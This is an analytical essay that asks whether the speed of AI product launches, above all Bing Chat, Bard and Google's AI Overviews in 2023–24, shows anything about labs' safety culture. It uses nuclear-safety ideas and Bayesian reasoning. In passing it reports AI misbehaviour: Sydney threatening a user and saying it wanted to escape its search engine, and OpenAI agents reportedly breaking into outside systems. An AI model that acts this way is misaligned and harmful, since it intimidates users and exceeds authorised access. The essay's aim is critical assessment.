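# What AI Product Launch Speed Reveals About Lab Safety Culture

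## What would launch speed have to show to count as evidence about safety culture?

Since early 2023, the companies that build the largest AI models, known as labs, have put chatbots into search engines, phones and office software, often soon after a rival's launch. The dates are public, and so are many of the failures, limits and withdrawals that followed. A lab that hurries may care less about safety, but to infer this from launch speed, an observer first needs to distinguish the several things "speed" can mean, some of which are good, and to define safety culture. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that decide what an organisation does when safety conflicts with schedule, cost or rivalry.

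### A term from Chernobyl

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the phrase "safety culture" in its summary report on the 1986 Chernobyl reactor explosion. Others used the phrase without agreeing on what it meant, so INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the set of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, which ensures that nuclear safety issues take priority and "receive the attention warranted by their significance". Early in the report, INSAG says that a good operator's policy statement makes plain that safety comes first, "overriding if necessary the demands of production or project schedules".

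*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) compares AI development with older industrial disasters. It describes how the Chernobyl plant put off the test that led to the accident for many hours, into the night, so that nearby factories could have the power to meet their end-of-quarter quotas. The late shift did not recognise the hazard that the delay had created. According to INSAG's second report on the accident, which the IAEA published in 1992, the test plan called for a thermal power of 700 megawatts. When the operators could not get the reactor back to that level, they changed the test conditions on the spot and began at 200 instead of stopping. Engineers at another plant had found in 1983 that inserting this reactor type's control rods, which should shut it down, could increase its power, but nobody corrected the design. INSAG concluded that the accident "flowed from deficient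 safety culture" among the designers and regulators as well as at the plant.

INSAG argued that attitudes are intangible but have tangible results, and that an assessor can work back from those results. Asking people directly is not much use, because everyone, INSAG predicted in the 1991 report, will reply, "But this is what we do already". So the IAEA experts proposed questions about conduct. Do staff follow the procedure even when a quicker method is available? What does a manager tell people who are worried about a delay in restarting the plant? After something goes wrong, how thorough is the review, and how strong is the correction? Edgar Schein, who studied organisational culture, similarly advised looking for places where what an organisation does conflicts with what it says it values, then working out what is driving the behaviour. His advice is quoted in nuclearsafety.info's *Nuclear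 Safety Culture*.

Nuclear inspectors have the advantage of being able to go inside the facilities they assess. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes IAEA site visits that cover documents and procedures, employees' attitudes to safety, communication and resource allocation, and it reports that researchers want comparable audits of AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors check whether a lab has a culture of looking for hidden faults before they become incidents, as well as whether policies exist.

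Almost nobody who wants to judge a lab can do this today, and what the labs publish about themselves doesn't fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' plans for managing severe risks, and eight of the twelve scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Burga (2024), in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*, reported on a letter from some current and former staff of the two labs warning that the public sees too little. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has since agreed to some outside scrutiny. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published in November 2026, names four outside organisations that will evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring, with a secure workplace on site and rules for talking to employees. Two days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not know whether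 its rival Anthropic was developing AI safely, according to Katz (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. If Altman doesn't know, newspaper readers certainly have to judge a lab by its conduct.

Judging safety culture by conduct can go wrong, as it did for INSAG, the IAEA's panel. Its first report, in 1986, relied on the Soviet account, which put nearly all the blame on the operators. The second report withdrew part of that. Some of the "violations" had broken no rule. For example, no rule at the time prohibited running the reactor continuously below 700 megawatts, though there should have been one. The panel still thought the operators had acted badly, but it shifted much of the blame to the design and to the regime around the plant. Early accounts of an AI failure also tend to come from the company concerned, and an outsider who relies on them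 can make the same mistake.

Kroll and colleagues add a different caution, which is that culture is not a component. Engineers tend to treat it as something to install, like an operating system, and then to expect a predictable reduction in risk. On their account culture determines which safety actions people can take and regard as legitimate; it doesn't take the actions. A junior employee may feel quite free to object to a launch and still lose the argument. A bad launch is therefore compatible with a lab full of careful people who had no power to stop it. (Under the definition above that would still count as a poor safety culture, since the organisation's priorities are what decided the matter.)

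### Why search is a useful place to look

A chatbot-search integration is a product in which a language model writes answers from pages that a search engine retrieves. In outline it works like this:

1. The system turns a person's question into one or more search queries, and the search engine returns a ranked list of pages.
2. Software picks passages from some of those pages and places them in the model's input, next to the question and the company's own instructions.
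3. The model writes an answer from that input, usually with links.
4. If the person replies, the earlier exchange goes back into the input and the process repeats.

Each step can fail. There may be no good page on an odd question, but the search engine returns something anyway. The chosen passage may come from a satirical article or a page written to manipulate chatbots. In an ordinary list of results, readers see the site's name and can discount it, but a fluent paragraph removes that cue or shrinks it to a small link. The language model can also misreport a good page, because it produces likely next words, and OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) acknowledges that these are sometimes false.

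Long conversations are the hardest to test for. By the twentieth turn the model is continuing a text that no tester ever wrote, and a team that has tried thousands of single questions may have no idea what happens there. (Microsoft capped the length of Bing's chats ten days after it unveiled the product in February 2023.)

These faults can also combine. Kroll and colleagues stress, drawing on the study of accidents, that a system can fail even when every part meets its specification. If a search engine correctly ranks a popular joke and a model faithfully summarises it, together they will produce a false answer, though testing either one alone would find no fault.

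These products have advantages for someone judging safety culture from outside. The launches have dates and the rival is visible, so an observer can see who moved first and how soon the other followed. Anyone can photograph a bad answer, which is not true of most things that go wrong inside a lab, though screenshots are a poor guide to how often the errors happen. And because a search engine still works without the chatbot, a company can shrink or withdraw the feature without losing much, so it can't claim it had no alternative when it leaves a known fault in place.

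The main drawback of using search failures as evidence is that most wrong search answers are only embarrassing or mildly harmful. A lab could be casual about bad cooking advice but strict about help with weapons, and its search failures would then make its safety culture look worse than it is. A record of search failures could also make a lab look better than it is, if the lab prevents minor errors but neglects serious risks.

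### Six clocks

"They moved fast" can refer to at least six measurements. The last concerns the system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards.

| Interval | What it measures | Haste is usually |
|---|---|---|
| Testing window | Time between testers receiving a model close to its final form and its launch | a bad sign |
| Response lag | Time between a rival's launch and the company's own competing launch | a bad sign, but a weak one |
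| Exposure ramp | How fast the number of people who can use the product grows after launch | a bad sign |
| Time to detection | Time between launch and the company recognising a failure | a good sign |
| Time to containment | Time between recognising a failure and stopping most of its effect | a good sign |
| Document lag | Time between launch and publication of the system card | a good sign |

A single score for "speed" would blur together companies that handle safety very differently, because both good and bad practice can combine fast and slow steps. A company that tests for a week, releases to everyone at once and then takes a month to fix a known fault is fast by the first and third measures and slow by the fifth, and it looks bad on all three. A company that tests for months, releases to a few thousand people and pulls the product within hours of a serious error is slow by the first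 and third measures and fast by the fifth, and it looks good on all three.

The word "usually" in the table matters because each of these signs can mislead. A short response lag may mean that executives panicked, or that the product had been finished for a year while the company waited for someone else to take the risk. A long testing window is no use if nobody with authority reads the results. A system card can appear on launch day because staff wrote it carefully beforehand or because they wrote very little.

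Launch speed also depends on which period is measured. OpenAI stated in 2023 that it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer between the end of training and public release. That period may well be longer than the testing window in the table, which starts only when testers have a near-final version of the model.

How quickly a company expands access to a product also affects how soon it detects failures. A rare failure will turn up sooner among ten million users than among ten thousand, so expanding access recklessly tends to shorten the time to detection. Someone who looked only at detection time would count that recklessness as evidence of a good safety culture.

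### How much one observation should move a belief

The likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how strongly an observation counts as evidence. Here, it is the probability of the observation if a lab is careful, divided by its probability if the lab is careless. A ratio above 1 favours "careful", a ratio below 1 favours "careless", and a ratio of 1 does not help tell the two apart.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an observer starts out at 50% that a lab is careful. The lab launches a feature, the feature misbehaves, and the lab carries out a quick rollback, meaning that it withdraws the feature, wholly or in part, and returns to an earlier state. Suppose a careful lab would do this with probability 0.6 and a careless one with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The starting odds were 1 to 1, so they become 2 to 1, and the observer should now be at 67%:

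(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

On these numbers, a quick rollback is decent evidence but far from proof. Careless companies also dislike bad headlines, so the second probability isn't close to zero. The numbers are guesses, because nobody has a list of labs known to be careful or careless from which to estimate them, and "careful" is a matter of degree. The exercise is still useful because it makes an observer ask what a careless lab would have done in the same position. People tend to skip that question when they already like or dislike the company.

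It also explains INSAG's impatience with "this is what we do already". Careful and careless organisations both publish statements about safety, so the ratio for a statement is close to 1. The informative cases are those in which safety conflicted with the schedule and the safe choice meant a loss for the company. A quick launch reveals little about a lab's priorities if no tester had found a problem, but a launch on the same date over a tester's written objection would reveal much more.

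Observations that share a cause can't simply be multiplied together. If one wave of bad press produces a rollback, an apology and a new policy, those responses are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A ratio of this kind also compares labs with one another. Kroll and colleagues describe "permanent rush cultures", in which schedule pressure regularly reduces safety margins, and they list the "AI race" framing and rapid product cycles as the AI version. If every lab hurries, haste doesn't help distinguish a better lab from a worse one, and they may all be moving too fast. INSAG faced a similar problem at Chernobyl, where it assumed local practices were typical of Soviet nuclear plants.

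### Learning from release, or testing on the public

There is a serious argument that fast release is part of being careful. OpenAI follows a policy it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps, watching what happens, and applying the lessons to the next one. In a 2023 statement, it justified this by the limits of laboratory testing, since no developer can predict all the ways people will use or abuse a product. A later post, *How we think about safety and alignment*, gives the fuller theory. OpenAI used to expect one sudden jump to very powerful AI, in which case ordinary products would offer few useful lessons and developers should be outsizedly cautious. This is how it explains its initial refusal to release GPT-2, an early language model. It now expects a series of gradually stronger systems, each of which is practice for the next, and so argues that "deployment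 aids rather than opposes safety".

Some rough arithmetic, again with invented numbers, shows why the argument is strong. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test team that runs 1,000 ordinary conversations a day will see it about once every 100 days. A public product with a million conversations a day will produce about ten cases on the first day. Good testers look for failures instead of sampling at random, so they will do better than this, but public use is still a very effective way to find strange and rare failures.

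Those ten cases also affected ten people, and if the company needs three days to notice and contain the fault, the number will be about thirty. The opposing view is that fast release shifts the burden of testing from the company to the public, which didn't agree to bear it. Kroll and colleagues describe a habit, across several industries, of pushing responsibility for failure onto operators and users. Their AI examples are providers who disclaim downstream harms and "human-in-the-loop" arrangements that shift liability to users and contractors. A warning under the search box that answers may be wrong fits this pattern, at least when the company uses it instead of fixing the fault.

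Altman has been fairly open about accepting some of this harm. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reported that in October 2026 he argued the world should put up with some misuse, scams and hacks because the benefits are far larger. *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that he also said nobody should accept catastrophic risks. In November, *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese account of a New York Times report, said he described recent break-ins by OpenAI's own AI agents, at several companies and in government systems, as lessons learned along the way, and contact with reality as the only known route to safety. Even if the benefits outweigh the harms overall, the company earns the revenue while the harm falls on others, including people who lose money to scams and the owners of those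 systems, who had not agreed to the break-ins.

Much of the disagreement is about the burden of proof, or who has to show what before a launch goes ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected that the company's post on safety and alignment tips this burden towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI does acknowledge in the post that some future risks may be unacceptable even relative to the benefits, and says it might then confine a system to trusted users or a restricted environment. It also acknowledges that lessons from earlier models are not definitive for later ones.

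The iterative deployment argument, as stated, supports releasing products in steps to people whose experience the company then studies, and doesn't justify haste. The 2023 version promised release to "a steadily broadening group of people" and expressed concern about developers who cut corners to get ahead. This implies that a lab should widen access gradually and detect and contain problems quickly, but it gives no reason for a short testing window. A lab that skips tests it could have run in-house, and then calls the public's complaints "learning", is not following the policy.

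One bad launch is consistent with both views, so what the company does afterwards is better evidence. If release is for learning, the company should find many of its failures before the press does, and the next product should arrive with tests for whatever the last one got wrong. If release simply shifts the risks of testing onto the public, the same kinds of error should recur at the next launch, and fixes should follow the headlines. In September 2026, Altman said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. If OpenAI works that way, its launch dates should change in response to test results and not to rivals' announcements.

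## What did the race between Bing and Bard show in 2023?

Microsoft and Google each opened a chatbot to the public in early 2023, six weeks apart, after some of their own staff had warned against it. Reporters soon obtained internal emails, a recording and screenshots, so outsiders can compare the launch dates with what employees knew at the time.

### Bing and Sydney

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, was a distant second to Google's. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), Microsoft began testing a chat feature for Bing, codenamed Sydney, in India in late 2020, using earlier models than the one it eventually launched. On 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user called Deepa Gupta complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had turned rude after Gupta compared it to a robot named Sofia. When Gupta threatened to report it, Sydney replied,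 "You are alone and powerless. You are irrelevant and doomed."

Mollman could not confirm that these replies were genuine, though they resemble what journalists got from Bing three months later. Gupta had also sworn at the chatbot and threatened it, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*, so this was not an ordinary search. Still, Gupta had clearly reported a fault, and Semafor found another forum user who wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who answered on the forum did not understand the complaint and asked whether it was about Bing.

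Microsoft launched the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a "limited preview". Visitors could try sample questions and join a waiting list. Microsoft said in its launch post that it would extend the preview to millions of people in the coming weeks. The model was an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced. Microsoft confirmed this five weeks later (Fortune, 2023).

Bing's problems emerged in long conversations. In the best-known case, the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. On 15 February, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could produce replies outside its "designed tone". It suggested that very long sessions can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model tends to copy the user's tone.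 Microsoft said that such replies took a lot of prompting to produce and that most users would never see them. It was considering a tool that would let people start afresh more easily.

Two days later Microsoft took the much blunter step of capping conversations at five turns (a turn is one question and its reply) and each user at fifty turns a day. Windows Central's *New Bing's 'Sydney' personality was secretly in testing for years by Microsoft* also records these limits. With a limit of five turns, the model's input never contains more than four earlier exchanges that could confuse it or that it could imitate. Within days Microsoft announced that it was raising the limit.

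The cap restricted a use that Microsoft had welcomed. In the same first-week post, the company had called the chat feature's ease of use an early success and said that people were turning to it for "social entertainment", which it had not fully foreseen. Microsoft's willingness to restrict that use counts in its favour, but Roose's column came out between the post and the cap. On 15 February, Microsoft knew about the fault and was considering a reset button. On 17 February, after the column, it cut conversations to a third of the length at which it had reported trouble. The engineers may have been planning a cap anyway, but from outside it looks like a response to the column.

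Microsoft's executives said at first that nobody could have known. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran its web services, wrote that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". Semafor reported that he later conceded the team seemed to have overlooked some complaints. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Scott may be right about the lab, but Microsoft had run a public trial, during which a member of the public reported the fault. The report went to somebody who didn't know what Sydney was.

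### Bard

Google had been slower to release chatbots. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, three people with knowledge of the process told the New York Times. The newspaper's April 2023 investigation, available from Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, drew on internal documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees of Microsoft and Google. Bloomberg spoke to 18 current and former workers for its own investigation of Google, published later that month and available from Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

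In December 2022, after ChatGPT's success, Google's leaders declared a "code red". Bloomberg's sources said that this changed the company's appetite for risk. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, met the research and safety executives on its Advanced Technology Review Council and told them that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard for a release. Jen Gennai, who led the group that reviewed new products against Google's AI principles, attended the meeting. In a recording that the Times reviewed, she described Walker's message as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line."

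Google announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, one day before Microsoft's event. A sample answer in Google's publicity credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system, but astronomers using a telescope in Chile had taken one in 2004. Within two days the mistake was in the news, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a single day. One person could have caught the error by checking that sentence, without a test team.

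The product itself came later. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March and called it an experiment.

### The intervals

| From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta's complaint, 23 November 2022 | Bing preview, 7 February 2023 | 76 |
| ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022 | Bing preview | 69 |
| ChatGPT's release | Bard's limited release, 21 March 2023 | 111 |
| Bing preview | Bard's limited release | 42 |
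| Bing preview | Microsoft's first-week post, 15 February | 8 |
| First-week post | Cap on Bing's conversations, 17 February | 2 |
| Gupta's complaint | Cap on Bing's conversations | 86 |

Microsoft's time to detection depends on the starting point. It was at most eight days from the public launch, which is quick, but 84 days from the complaint. Time to containment was two days on either count, which is to Microsoft's credit.

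Google's response lag also depends on which date is used. Google was 42 days behind Microsoft by release date but a day ahead by announcement date, and it made its expensive mistake in the announcement. Someone who looked only at the 21 March release would conclude that Google had not rushed.

Microsoft's 69-day lag behind ChatGPT is misleading for a different reason. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and investor as well as its rival. After trying OpenAI's newest model, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, decided over the summer of 2022 that the technology was ready and told every product team to adopt AI. The plan therefore predated ChatGPT, and Microsoft was trying to get ahead of Google. Google was the one reacting, and an earlier article by Mollman (2023), published three days after the Bing event, described it as "caught off guard" by the speed of Microsoft's rollout.

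The testing periods are harder to establish. Microsoft tested Sydney in India for two years, but most of that time was spent on older models, and nobody has published the date on which its testers received the near-final one. Google staff had Bard for at least three weeks before its release, because an employee posted an objection after trying it in February. That gave Google enough time to hear what staff thought.

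OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4 when it announced the model on 14 March. By then, Bing's users had been talking to an early version for 35 days, so the document lag was five weeks for them and zero for everyone else. OpenAI said it spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before public release, but that period ends in March, and Bing began giving people on its waiting list access in February.

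### What the staff had warned about

From about May 2022, ethicists and other employees at Microsoft warned in writing that the technology behind the planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of society. Some argued that the technology was particularly unsuited to a search engine because it sometimes produced untrue details. Five current and former employees told the Times that Microsoft did not consistently enforce its own guidelines on responsible AI. Three people involved said that ethics specialists asked what data OpenAI had used and got no answer.

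As the launch approached, Microsoft was also breaking up Ethics and Society, one of its largest ethics teams. It moved most of the members to other groups in October 2022. The few who were left joined the Bing team's daily meetings. After the launch, they recorded further worries that people could come to depend on the chatbot, believe its mistakes or take it for a human. Microsoft laid them off in mid-March.

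Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, disputed this account. She said that experts from across the company had worked on Bing, that key people did have access to the training data, and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate. She added that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Such work can continue after a team is disbanded, so the layoffs are weaker evidence than they first appear.

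The ethicists' warnings that the Times described were about disinformation, accuracy and dependence. None of them described a chatbot that turns hostile after fifteen questions, as Sydney did. If Microsoft had acted on every warning, it might still have launched with that fault. Gupta's forum post did describe the fault, but no ethicist is known to have seen the post.

The most quoted piece of evidence is an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft technology executive, sent in March 2023. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment to "worry about things that can be fixed later". He argued that the first company to introduce a product becomes the long-term winner simply because it started first, and that the difference is sometimes "measured in weeks". The email is an unusually direct statement of priorities, but he sent it after the Bing launch, so it can't have caused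 that launch. It shows what one executive still believed a month after Sydney had been on the front page.

Later evidence also counts against his claim about first movers. In October 2023 Nadella testified at the US antitrust trial of Google and denied that AI had dramatically shifted Bing's market share (Fortune, 2023). He said even the app downloads were not "something you write home about". Nadella had a reason to play down Bing's gains, since the government was arguing that Google's dominance was hard to break. Still, Microsoft seems to have gained little from its six-week lead.

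Google asked employees to try Bard before its launch, and Bloomberg saw screenshots of their discussion. One tester called Bard "a pathological liar". Another reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee wrote in an internal group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many of them agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

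Gennai had by then told her group to expect compromises. Google gave each product a readiness score in several categories. At a meeting in December, she said child safety still required 100%, but for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias, "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something" and still launch. The remark is better evidence of a deliberate trade-off than of the carelessness people often cite it to prove, since Google lowered one threshold and kept the other. No company ships a language model with zero bias, and a threshold of 99% may never have been realistic. But the timing is awkward, because the competition had changed that December while Google had learned nothing new about bias.

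In March two reviewers on Gennai's team wrote a risk evaluation of Bard and recommended that Google block the release. What happened next is in dispute:

- People familiar with the process told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks. Bloomberg's sources said that she overruled the evaluation.
- Gennai told the Times that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to give a view on whether to proceed. She said that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and "actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration".
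- She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had escalated the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved "a limited experimental launch" with further training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers.

These accounts could all be true, because a manager can add risks to a list, lower the severity of others and delete the recommendation at the bottom in one edit. Gennai told the Times that the recommendation didn't belong there. If Gennai made all of these changes, the senior leaders received a longer list of risks without the reviewers' recommendation against launching. The most important fact still missing from the Google story is whether those leaders knew that the reviewers wanted to block Bard.

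Google spokesman Brian Gabriel said that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees told Bloomberg that the safety checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Both investigations relied heavily on people unhappy enough to talk to reporters, so they are a poor guide to how many employees objected. The recording, the email and the screenshots don't have that weakness.

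### The India test that skipped the safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI had a formal check meant to prevent a rushed release. Microsoft (2023), in a submission to the British government that October, described a joint Deployment Safety Board whose processes dated from 2021. The two companies had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review. Once a model reached one, teams had to document its risks, tests and countermeasures, and the board examined these before the first release or any later use in a product. Microsoft then ran its own review. It said that GPT-4 had gone through the joint process.

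In June 2024, Roose (2024), the columnist who had talked to Sydney, reported claims by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher on OpenAI's governance team. Kokotajlo said that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, before the wider rollout, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, then unreleased. He had been told that Microsoft did not get the board's approval beforehand. He said the board found out through a series of reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider rollout.

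Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied this, saying that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved the first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. The article was published with this denial, which remains in the NZ Herald version. Microsoft reversed itself after publication. Shaw said that "after more research," the company had found that Bing ran "a small flight" (a trial on a small share of users) with results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He said the board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but had approved it later.

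Some later coverage gets the date of this reversal wrong. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in the New Yorker, which Semafor covered in *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). A summary of the investigation on the Indian news site Madhyamam, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, has Microsoft confirming the test only after the New Yorker story. But the confirmation was already in the updated Times article in 2024, and in a letter to Altman that year from Warren and Trahan, two members of the US Congress. Microsoft publicly admitted the test at least seventeen months after it happened, and only because a former employee had spoken to a newspaper.

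Most Indian users probably got an older model, while a few got early GPT-4. That would reconcile Microsoft's 2023 statement that Sydney in India used "earlier models" with its 2024 admission of a small trial of early GPT-4. Nobody has shown publicly which of the two Gupta was talking to. If it was the older model, Microsoft's engineers could reasonably have hoped that a better one would fix the rudeness. If it was early GPT-4, Microsoft had a public report of the fault in nearly the same model eleven weeks before launch.

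According to Madhyamam's summary, Farrow and Marantz also found that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. Tasha McCauley, then on OpenAI's board of directors, heard about it informally after a board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the breach as "kind of completely ignored". Microsoft's 2024 statement covers the model, the small scale, the missing review and the later approval, but not who objected or what the safety board did when it found out.

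Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for very advanced AI, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. She said the model itself did not pose a huge risk, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. But the precedent concerned her, because OpenAI needed safety processes that people reliably followed before the technology became more powerful. TechCrunch counted the episode among the red flags that led OpenAI's directors to briefly dismiss Altman in November 2023.

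In the same trial, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about another attempt to get round the board. She said under oath that Altman had falsely told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the board's review (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). The jury rejected Musk's claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, not the board's procedures.

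The India test is stronger evidence about safety culture than the date of the Bing launch. A review held after a trial can't prevent any harm the trial does, and everyone involved learns that the rule is optional. Microsoft wasn't under great commercial pressure to go ahead without the review, since the trial was small and waiting for the board would presumably have delayed it by a few weeks at most. Microsoft's denial also shows that outsiders could not rely on its first statement, whether Shaw was misled or the company did not know which model its own search engine had been running in India.

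### Competition or culture?

Google's history makes it hard to infer weak safety cultures from the speed of the 2023 launches alone. Pichai was chief executive both when Google held Meena back in 2020 and when it released Bard in 2023. The company had refused to release a chatbot to the public for more than two years, then launched one within four months of ChatGPT's release. Competition from a rival with an estimated 100 million monthly users could explain such a fast change, which a fixed culture can't. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, called the result "a race to the bottom".

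One objection to this is that safety culture only shows when safety conflicts with something else the company wants, and Google faced little such conflict before ChatGPT. No competitor had a popular chatbot, and a chatbot that made false claims could only damage Google's very profitable search business, so Google gave up little by being cautious. Its priorities of December 2022 may have been there all along, in which case competition exposed Google's culture rather than changing it.

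Google's conduct during its slow years supports the objection. In late 2020 it blocked its leading AI ethics researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, from publishing a paper on the dangers of large language models, and both were out of the company by the following February. (Gebru had also criticised the company's diversity efforts, and Google accused Mitchell of breaking its code of conduct by copying work emails to a personal account.) In January 2022 it refused to let another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, publish a critical paper. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside a few sensitive areas. An observer who used launch speed as a proxy for safety culture would have rated Google highly in those years, even though, by these accounts, it was hard on people who pointed out what was wrong with chatbots.

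Some of Google's apparent prudence was probably bureaucracy, and not everyone inside the company thought its slowness had been a virtue. A former employee said that before the code red, Google's engineers often couldn't get access to its most advanced models and tried out ideas on other companies' models instead. Gaurav Nemade, who had managed Google's chatbot work until 2020, saw "some positive changes" in the new urgency.

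The likelihood ratio helps sort out which facts matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after a success like ChatGPT's a careful company would launch a rival within four months with probability 0.7, and a careless one with probability 0.9. The ratio is about 0.78, so an observer who began at 50% that Google was careful drops only to 44%. Suppose also that a manager would delete a recommendation to stop from a risk evaluation with probability 0.1 at a careful company and 0.4 at a careless one. The ratio for the edited evaluation is then 0.25, and the observer, again starting at 50%, drops to 20%. But if Gennai is right and the rules for experiments told reviewers to list risks and leave the decision to others, the edit was closer to routine. The first probability might then be 0.3, and the observer ends at 43%. With these numbers, resolving the dispute about that one document could change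 the observer's estimate far more than the 111-day launch does.

Bing's launch supports the same conclusion. Microsoft had more than two years of trials, several rounds of adversarial testing and a joint safety board. It still launched with a fault that a user had described in public, because the complaint never reached anyone who could act on it. A longer trial would have sent more forum posts to the same confused representative. (Small trials can also miss faults when staff are attentive, but that is a separate problem.) At Google, by contrast, the warnings reached the people in charge of reviewing the launch, and Google launched anyway. Haste can contribute to both Microsoft's inattention and Google's decision, but only the decision shows much about a company's priorities.

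### "Preview" and "experiment"

Neither company released a finished product to everybody, and that defence deserves more credit than it got at the time. Microsoft started with a waiting list. It told the British government that it had chosen an incremental release to deal with problems before they spread, and that before the preview a mixed team had repeatedly attacked the system while others tested it as ordinary users would. It added filters, links to sources and, later, the limit on turns. Google opened Bard to some users, with disclaimers, and said it had limited the release because of its internal debates. The known damage was also slight, though Sydney unsettled a columnist and a number of other people.

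If the launches really were trials, they were meant to find faults, and Microsoft responded as it should have by containing the problems in two days. This is the best argument for seeing 2023 as an example of iterative deployment.

But Microsoft's preview was small only compared with a search engine's usual audience. It had testers in 169 countries within the first week and was open to everyone in about five weeks. On the first day, before it had any results from the preview, Microsoft announced that it would expand to millions of people within weeks. When the results were bad, it capped the length of conversations and kept adding users. That may have been sensible, since the cap dealt with the main fault, but it means that user growth followed the original plan rather than the test results.

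The label "experiment" served a purpose inside Google as well as outside. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders thought the public might forgive the shortcomings of products with that label. Gennai said that because Bard was an experiment, it was not her reviewers' place to recommend for or against it. A real experiment would normally need someone with the authority to stop it, but here the label seems to have removed the recommendation to stop without changing the launch date.

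Google at first kept Bard separate from its main search page, where a false answer would have reached far more people. It also spent about a year on limited testing of AI-written answers on that page, a feature it later called AI Overviews.

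## Did a year of limited testing protect Google's AI Overviews?

Google called the test the Search Generative Experience (SGE), and it placed a summary written by a language model above the usual list of links. *3 new ways generative AI can help you search* (Esmaeilzadeh and Venkatachary, 2023) announced on 25 May 2023 that Google was opening the test to people in the United States who had joined a waiting list and were willing to switch it on. In March 2024, Google began trying the summaries on some ordinary users as well, according to Search Engine Land. *Generative AI in Search* (Reid, 2024) announced the general launch in the United States on 14 May, under the name AI Overviews. Tech Edition's *Google unveils AI overviews in the US* reported that Reid, the head of Google Search, planned to reach more than a billion users by the end of the year.

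Google launched AI Overviews 355 days after the first volunteers got access, a long wait compared with Bard's. The test of the launched version was probably shorter, because that version ran on Gemini, a family of models Google first released in December 2023. The volunteers can't have had anything close to the final model for much more than five months.

### Glue, rocks and a geology website

Within two weeks of the launch, bad answers were all over social media. *Google's AI search setback*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer, collected several. Google's overviews had suggested putting glue in pizza and petrol in spaghetti, and had stated that only 17 American presidents were white. Many of the most popular screenshots were fake, but Platformer itself reproduced one of the strangest answers, which recommended eating one to three rocks a day.

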